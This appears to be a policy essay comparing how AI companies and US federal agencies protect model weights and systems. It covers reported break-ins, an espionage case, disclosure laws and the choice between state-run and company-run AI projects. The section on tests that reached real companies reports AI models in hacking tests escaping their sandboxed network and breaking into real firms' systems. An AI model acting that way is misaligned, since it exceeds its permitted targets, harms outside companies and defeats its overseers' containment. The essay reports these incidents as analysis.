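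Outside checks are even more limited. AI companies hold ordinary security certifications, which auditors grant after checking that a company follows its own controls. They also pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI has added a second reward program for problems specific to AI, such as text that tricks a user's AI agent into leaking private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. These programs find real flaws, but outsiders choose what to test, so the results don't measure a company's overall security. There appears to be no public audit of how well any of the three companies protects its model weights.

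### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI handled an earlier break-in poorly. In 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of the break-in only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The company didn't tell the police or the FBI. According to Business Insider, OpenAI said the hacker was a private individual with no government ties and had not reached its source code.

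In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI's systems with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Hacktron said it accessed an internal code repository before reporting the flaws to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). The flaws also exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

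The following month, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic bought from other companies, according to Cathedral. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post report, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the data the agents could reach.

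Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more of Anthropic's account. The company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the rules of Anthropic's bounty program and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good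 research practice and kept its access to a minimum.

Most of these claims are compatible. Cathedral's agents could have failed elsewhere for days and then found a way in within 12 hours. Only someone with the logs could settle the dispute over the rules. Both companies also have a stake in which account people believe. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs its customers' trust.

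Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post and said the researchers had found significant problems. In his view, connecting outside software to a company's systems is risky for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic's word "limited" is fair for the weights, but less so for its research. According to 凤凰网, the Slack messages included discussions of advanced models, and a spy could learn training methods from such messages without access to the weights.

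Anthropic cut off the intruders the day its monitoring flagged them, which was quick by federal standards. OPM took almost a year to notice its second intruder. But Cathedral was trying to find and report flaws. A foreign intelligence service would probably have worked more slowly and tried harder to avoid detection.

Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of its coding product in a 2026 release, including 44 switches for unreleased features, according to Digital Applied, a technology vendor. Copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. The code was for the software around the model and did not contain the model's weights.

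### A recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. It reported the device to the FBI, and agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

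The engineer, a Saudi citizen, pleaded not guilty on November 6. He faces one charge of intercepting spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Prosecutors say the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and child, and the FBI has looked into possible espionage. So far, prosecutors have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets.

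In late November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond (Compton, *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed*, 2026). His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence for either theory. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to treat the investigation as finished (凤凰网, *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*, 2026). The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

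Whatever the jury decides, the case offers some evidence about OpenAI's defenses. Prosecutors date the device to about September 28, so the company apparently found it within a few days. It also called the FBI promptly, which it did not do in 2023. But according to the complaint, security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. The room itself had no camera until OpenAI found the device.

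In 2024 a grand jury indicted a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, on charges of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He had begun copying files in May 2022, and Google didn't discover this until around the end of 2023. By then Google had been running BeyondCorp, its zero trust network, for years, but zero trust lets employees open the files they need for their jobs, and Ding needed many of the files he copied.

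### Tests that reached real companies

Some of the summer's security incidents began inside the AI companies. Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them simulated targets on a network the models should not be able to leave. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped from such a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

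Anthropic then searched its transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside companies, the earliest in April, according to McKerchar of the security company Sophos. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three victims had not noticed. By early September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

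A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran these tests together, left the models connected to the internet, according to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*. The models had instructions to attack simulated targets but attacked real ones. Anthropic said they had not tried to copy themselves out or to escape.

Irregular's chief executive helped write the standard reference on protecting model weights, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the mistake. It was more like the lapses at the State and Energy Departments, where routine work went undone because no team took responsibility for it.

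OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database, classifies the case as actual harm because the models entered real companies' systems. None of the disclosures suggests that Anthropic's weights leaked, but the incidents bear on the security of the weights because keeping them secret also depends on controlling what leaves a network. A simple alert for outgoing traffic from machines that should have had none could have caught the first case in April. Anthropic found it more than three months later, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

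McKerchar called OpenAI's incident more a failure of containment than a story about a new kind of attacker, and drew much the same lesson from Anthropic's. He is right about the cause but slightly understates the problem, because a forgotten connection does far more damage when the program on the other side is good at hacking.

### Speed against secrecy

An AI company has a stronger commercial reason than an agency to guard its secrets, since a rival that steals them can take its customers. But security also slows research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and a set of strict controls would slow its work by 10 percent, or 1.2 months a year. The controls are worth it to the company only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than:

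1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points

The calculation uses invented numbers, and it leaves out harm to people outside the company. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company. A company weighing only its own lead will therefore spend too little on security. But many useful controls, such as security keys, take almost no research time, so the need to move fast is a weak reason for not having them.

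Investors can push AI companies toward weaker or stronger security, because they want new models quickly but would also punish a company whose best model was stolen. They can only punish a theft they know about, however, and OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year.

Openness among staff is hard to give up because researchers work faster when they can read one another's code and argue about results on Slack. The same openness makes a break-in more valuable to an attacker. Researchers also routinely take their know-how to rivals without stealing any files, since California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

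Some employees have pressed for tighter security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, told its board in a 2023 memo that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies. OpenAI fired him the next year. He has said the memo was part of the reason, but OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

### What the law requires

State laws now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, but a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 percent of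 any large developer's yearly revenue.

The California law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore never have to report a spy who copied a model and used it quietly. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers is stricter on this point. It asks signatories, who include all three companies, to report a serious breach involving a model's weights within five days.

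New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline for safety incidents to 72 hours. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits would bring developers closer to what FISMA has long required of agencies, though auditors could check documents more carefully than systems, as they have at agencies.

### Like Google or like a typical company?

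Google DeepMind differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in that it can draw on a parent company that has spent more than 15 years rebuilding its defenses after a Chinese attack. OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger and had no decades-old systems to replace, but they have grown very fast and connected a lot of other companies' software to their own systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably resemble leading technology firms in how they guard their model weights. Anthropic's two-person approval and limits on outgoing data go well beyond what most companies do, and no theft of weights from either company is publicly known. The defenses on their everyday business systems look more like those of an ordinary large company. Within two months, two small teams using AI tools got into internal systems at both companies, reaching code at one and research discussions at the other. On RAND's scale, a team of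 three people in India is far closer to a level 2 attacker than to a state intelligence service.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI companies, because they invite researchers to attack them and then confirm what the researchers found. If banks let Hacktron and Cathedral attack them too, many would probably do no better. Frequent attacks by friendly hackers should also make AI companies safer over time.

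It is much harder to say whether the weights would survive a serious theft attempt by a foreign government. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that they would, since the CIA was slow to notice that its own hacking tools had been stolen. The public has figures on how many agencies use strong logins or have working event logs, but none of the three companies publishes comparable figures, such as how many employees can reach the weights or how often a red team has managed to copy them. Without these, outsiders cannot calculate deadline lag or comparative lag for the practices that matter most.

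## Predictions for state-run and company-run AI projects

No US agency appears to be training a general AI model to rival those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so there is no state-run project to compare with theirs on security. The federal record can still support some predictions, but how useful it is depends on who would run the project, because people use "state-run" for anything from an office in the Commerce Department to a private company with a defense contract.

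### Four ways to run a project

The government could put the project in an office inside an existing agency. The staff would then be federal employees who used the agency's networks and login system and followed its purchasing rules.

Congress could instead create a new federal body with its own budget, director and hiring rules, as it did with NASA in 1958. NASA took over the laboratories and staff of an older agency, so even a new body can inherit old systems.

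A national laboratory, such as Los Alamos, is a third possibility. The government owns the site and pays for the work, but a contractor employs the scientists and runs the computers.

Finally, a private company could keep its model and follow government security rules, much as makers of military aircraft do. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might control AI companies, argues that a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic because the industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the government will instead take control step by step.

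Much of the recent debate over nationalizing AI companies is about who should own them, which matters less for security than how they are run. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership because they believe commercial incentives have corrupted both companies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes nationalization, mainly because he expects it to harm competition and innovation, and also objects to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each large AI company. But if the government owned half of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI's engineers would still patch its servers, and security would change only if the new owner changed the rules, the staff or the budget.

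### The Genesis Mission after one year

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a state-run AI project. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page describes a plan to join the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI into "a single integrated system".

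The mission has grown quickly. Its first-year cohort has 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*), and in October 2026 the department announced $159 million in second-phase awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By then, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*).

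Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for the mission's work across three offices. For now, the department is running on stopgap funding. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and would take a decade. Evidently, even a project that the president favors can depend on yearly budgets.

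The Genesis Mission combines several of these arrangements. A federal department directs it, contractor-run laboratories do much of the work, and companies supply models and computing. About 15 agencies have joined, along with a consortium that has grown from about 40 organizations in July to around 70. This breadth helps the science but makes the project harder to secure. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, notes that nuclear weapons systems stay on isolated networks, but that AI training and shared cloud tools often run in less restricted environments. He expects attackers to turn to the laboratories' partners as the laboratories themselves get harder to break into.

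Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS. A copy of the weights is presumably there too, so a contractor-run laboratory may already be guarding some of a company's most valuable files. A published inspector general evaluation of how well the laboratory protects them would be better evidence for these predictions than most of the civilian agencies' record.

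### The argument that only the state can protect the weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher who had warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies, made the best-known case for state protection in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that a rival who steals the weights no longer needs to match the money and talent that produced them. He expects foreign governments to eventually devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to such thefts.

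Aschenbrenner thinks companies could stop ordinary industrial espionage, as secretive trading firms do, but not an all-out effort by China. He thinks only the government can vet employees intensively, threaten people who leak secrets with prison, guard data centers like military bases and draw on the NSA's knowledge. He cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably steal an AI model's weights even after a private company's crash security program. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

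The point about legal powers is the strongest part of the argument. The expert's estimate is much weaker, since Aschenbrenner gives neither the expert's name nor their reasoning. He also concedes that the government's security record isn't perfect. His list of what foreign spies can do includes the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government. He presents this as evidence of the spies' skill, but it is at least as strong evidence of a weak defense, since almost everyone at OPM could log in with only a password.

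By contrast, the blogger Juraj Bednar (2024) argues in *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I* that if a model is worth so much, its owner can buy better protection than a government would provide. The federal record on patches and logs gives this some support. But a company can't buy the power to investigate foreign agents, and it has little reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that companies may lack the resources or information to protect their weights alone.

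A better reply to Aschenbrenner is that the state can use its powers to help an AI project without running it. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* points out that governments keep most military technology secret without controlling the whole industry that makes it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* recommends that the government help developers protect their unreleased models. Aschenbrenner's essay *IV. The Project* is partly consistent with this view. He predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028 but says it could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government.

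Voluntary help might not be enough, though. Aschenbrenner argues that a company won't accept controls that slow its research by 10 percent while its rivals go without them. That is a good reason to impose the same rules on every company, but it doesn't show that the government has to run one.

### A warning about both sides

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and data center builders. The Harrises are even more alarmed than Aschenbrenner about the AI companies' security. They write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading companies, and that insiders told them foreign states regularly stole model weights.

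The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The anonymous insiders' account could also be true, because a competent spy would keep such a theft quiet. But the insiders can be wrong, and outsiders can't tell how much of their account is rumor without seeing their evidence.

The Gladstone report concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee a national AI project, seven months before the White House gave that department the Genesis Mission. Yet most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. They worried mainly about the pace of AI and the need to deploy talent and money quickly, rather than missed security deadlines. Harris and Harris would therefore limit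 the government to supervising the project, monitoring its security and paying for protections that investors won't fund. Some company insiders wanted the state to go further and nationalize the most advanced AI research. One researcher at a leading company asked Harris and Harris to recommend this while they were working on an earlier report.

State control also carries the risk that political leaders will order a project to admit people whom its security staff would have kept out, and a smart card doesn't stop someone who has official permission. *DOGE as a National Cyberattack* (Schneier, February 2025) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency gained access to systems at the Treasury and OPM. A company's chief executive could give a similar order, however. A federal judge blocked further access at the Treasury on February 8, and courts might be slower to intervene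 at a private company. The risk is real, but it isn't a clear reason to prefer company-run projects.

### One project or several

If the government merged the leading companies' work, spies would have fewer places to attack. Forethought's essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) has a section on whether this would make a theft less likely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

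A single merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for each of them and closer ties to government experts. But if it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. It would also be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the effect of merging on theft is unclear. They lean against merging, but mainly because they fear giving so much power to one organization.

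A reader of the essay objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27 percent

A single project would then be safer even if its chance of theft were 20 percent, twice that of any one company. The advantage shrinks if the companies' models differ, because a thief who steals from the least secure company may get an inferior model. It also shrinks if one flaw in shared software exposes all three companies, since the chance of at least one theft is then closer to 10 percent.

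Hadshar and Davidson think the government could avoid the trade-off by providing or requiring strong security at several companies. They admit that auditors might find it hard to check compliance. The federal record makes this a serious concern, because agencies did far better at rejecting forged email, which anyone could verify, than at configuring cloud settings that outsiders couldn't see.

### Which causes of delay would carry over

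The reasons civilian agencies fall behind don't apply equally to every kind of project.

| Cause of delay | Office in an agency | New federal body | Contractor-run laboratory | Company under government rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems | Yes | Only those it inherits | Often | Few |
| Yearly budgets and shutdowns | Yes | Unless Congress exempts it | Yes, through its funding | Little |
| Federal pay scale | Yes | Unless Congress exempts it | No | No |
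| Federal purchasing rules | Yes | Unless Congress exempts it | Partly | Little |
| Unclear division of duties | Yes | Less at first | Yes | Possible between company and government |
| Paperwork in place of working defenses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Pressure to release products | Little | Little | Little | Strong |

An AI office inside a civilian agency would be affected by everything that slows civilian agencies, so audits of those agencies are a good guide to how quickly it would adopt modern cybersecurity practices. For a national AI project, Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year. They note that Congress is reluctant to grant it because it gives lawmakers less control over the budget.

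The Energy Department's own audits are a better guide to a contractor-run laboratory than the average of 23 agencies. The contractor can pay more than the federal scale, but audits have still repeatedly found missing patches and confusion over who was responsible for them.

The government can be stricter with a company than with its own agencies. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for everyone, according to a Reuters story quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). CISA has no comparable power over a department that ignores a directive. But an order that takes effect quickly can still be poorly judged. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, Anthropic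 said that the government had not told it what the specific concern was and that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees.

Rules for companies would also need independent testers. One option is federally funded research centers, which contractors run for the government. In a proposal for testing models, FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that these centers don't depend on AI developers for money because their agreements restrict outside work. It also acknowledges that adding a tester would take extra time and resources.

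### What civilian audits don't measure

FISMA evaluators check logs, inventories and patches. They report little on how well the government catches spies, vets staff or guards buildings, the main government strengths in Aschenbrenner's argument.

Counterintelligence may be the most important of them. Specialists repeatedly told Harris and Harris that ordinary defenses couldn't protect a national project unless a team also hunted for foreign agents and disrupted their operations. A company can't legally do much of this, but the FBI and the intelligence agencies could do it on the company's behalf. The need for counterintelligence is therefore a stronger argument for government involvement than for government ownership.

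Vetting is a slower and less reliable advantage. A standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The article adds that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so many of the best candidates might never get a clearance. That figure counts researchers worldwide by where they took their first degrees, and the share at American companies may differ. Harris and Harris found the official process too slow to be practical and suggested private background checks. Vetting also doesn't always prevent theft, since Joshua Schulte had a clearance when he took the CIA's hacking tools.

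The strictest controls don't need to apply to everyone. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that most research doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model. Only small groups would have to work in sealed rooms under constant supervision. The NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks after Edward Snowden copied its secret files. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for its weights, so this defense doesn't depend on state control.

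Physical security is a clearer case for government help. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of a large data center. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The cheapest versions of the attack have simple fixes, but companies need to know about them first, and most people who do work in the military or intelligence.

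Protecting an AI project against the most capable attackers would probably require new buildings, whether the state or a company ran it. Harris and Harris report that several teams studied whether existing data centers could reach that standard and preliminarily concluded that they could not. *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights*, a summary of a talk, suggests that the research alone could take five years. A company's modern offices and cloud accounts would therefore give it less of an advantage here than in securing logins or patching software.

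### Access to AI for defense

AI companies can use a new model before anyone else, which gives them an advantage in using AI to find their own security flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it first gave access to a select group that included Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, according to the Center for Internet Security's *What States Need to Know About Mythos* (2026). The aim was to fix important software before hackers could find its flaws. Agencies that run the same software would benefit from those fixes without having the model.

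Direct access can depend on politics. The Defense Department is phasing out its Anthropic contracts by the end of 2026, while other agencies continue to use the company's models, as Richmond (2026) reported in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*. The department can still buy from other developers, but it will lack some of the best tools for finding flaws. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the government was adopting AI slowly, partly because of data privacy rules he considered unnecessary.

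There are no good public figures on how many agencies use AI to look for flaws, so the size of the delay is unknown. Early access also doesn't guarantee good security. Small teams using AI got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's business systems in the fall of 2026, even though both companies had excellent models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on who may use advanced models could divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. Repairs are probably a bigger problem than access for most agencies, which have long lists of known but unpatched flaws.

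### A worked estimate

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the federal record should change a prediction, and how that amount depends on the numbers chosen.

Suppose a state-run project and a company start on the same day, and both plan to collect usable logs from 90 percent of their machines. Before looking at any evidence, we assume even odds, or 1 to 1, that the state-run project will finish later.

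Next, suppose that organizations that will finish later are four times as likely as those that will finish earlier to have a record as poor as the agencies'. If the organization running the project had that record itself, the odds that it would finish later would become 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

But the record belongs to other organizations, so it should count for less. One way to discount it is to give it a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

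Odds that the state-run project is later = 4^*w*

Chance = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

| Weight on the federal record | Odds | Chance that the state-run project is later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A weight of 0.75 on the civilian record seems reasonable for an office inside a civilian agency, because the office would inherit nearly all the causes of delay. A weight of 0.5 might be fair for a contractor-run laboratory, and 0.25 for a well-funded new body. The civilian record should get almost no weight in judging a company under government rules, except as a warning that the rules may arrive late or reward paperwork.

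The chance also depends on how well the record distinguishes late organizations from others. With a weight of 0.5, the chance is 59 percent if the record is twice as likely for a late organization as for one that isn't late, and 76 percent if it is ten times as likely. People could reasonably disagree about the weight or the ratio, but only quite extreme values would make the result close to certain.

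Agencies failed many of the audits for the same reasons, such as poor inventories and short budgets, so the later bad audits add much less evidence than the first. If five audits were mistakenly counted as separate evidence, and each multiplied the odds by four, even odds would become 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9 percent chance.

The calculation can also favor the state. Suppose that, for guarding a building against armed intruders, the government's record is four times as likely for an organization that will finish earlier as for one that will finish later. With a weight of 0.5, the chance that the state-run project is later falls to 33 percent. A project that finishes later could also be more secure if, for example, it was late to set up logging but runs on an isolated network, while the company has perfect logs and hundreds of connections to outside software.

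### Predictions that could be checked

The percentages below are judgments based on the whole record, not results of the calculation. Each applies only if someone creates the project or rules it describes.

| Project or rules | Prediction | Chance | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in a civilian agency | After two years, it lacks usable logs from 90 percent of its machines | 70% | Inspector general's evaluation |
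| New federal body with multi-year funding | All staff log in with a card or security key within a year | 85% | Inspector general's evaluation |
| New federal body that requires full clearances | After a year, at least a tenth of its technical jobs are empty or held by people awaiting clearance | 80% | GAO review or testimony to Congress |
| The Genesis Mission | Its first public security audit finds incomplete inventories or unclear duties among its partners | 75% | GAO or the Energy Department's inspector general |
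| Company rules with outside tests and loss of federal contracts as the penalty | Every covered company requires two people to approve access to weights within six months of the deadline | 75% | Published test results |
| The same company rules with self-reporting and no penalty | Every covered company does so by the same date | 40% | A later outside test |
| Any state-run project that relies on a company's models | It starts using a new model to find its own flaws at least three months after the developer does | 80% | Contracts and release announcements |

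The prediction about security keys is optimistic because a new body could require them before its staff started using passwords. Collecting logs is harder, since an office in an older agency would have to get some of them from systems it didn't control. The predictions for the two sets of company rules differ, at 75 and 40 percent, because outside checks and penalties have mattered so much for agencies and their suppliers.

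A new federal body with modern equipment, steady funding and freedom from the federal pay scale would be the most informative test. If it still took two years to collect its logs, old systems, budgets and pay would look like much weaker explanations for delays elsewhere, and the civilian record would deserve a weight far above 0.25. If it finished within a few months, old systems and budgets would probably explain most of those delays.
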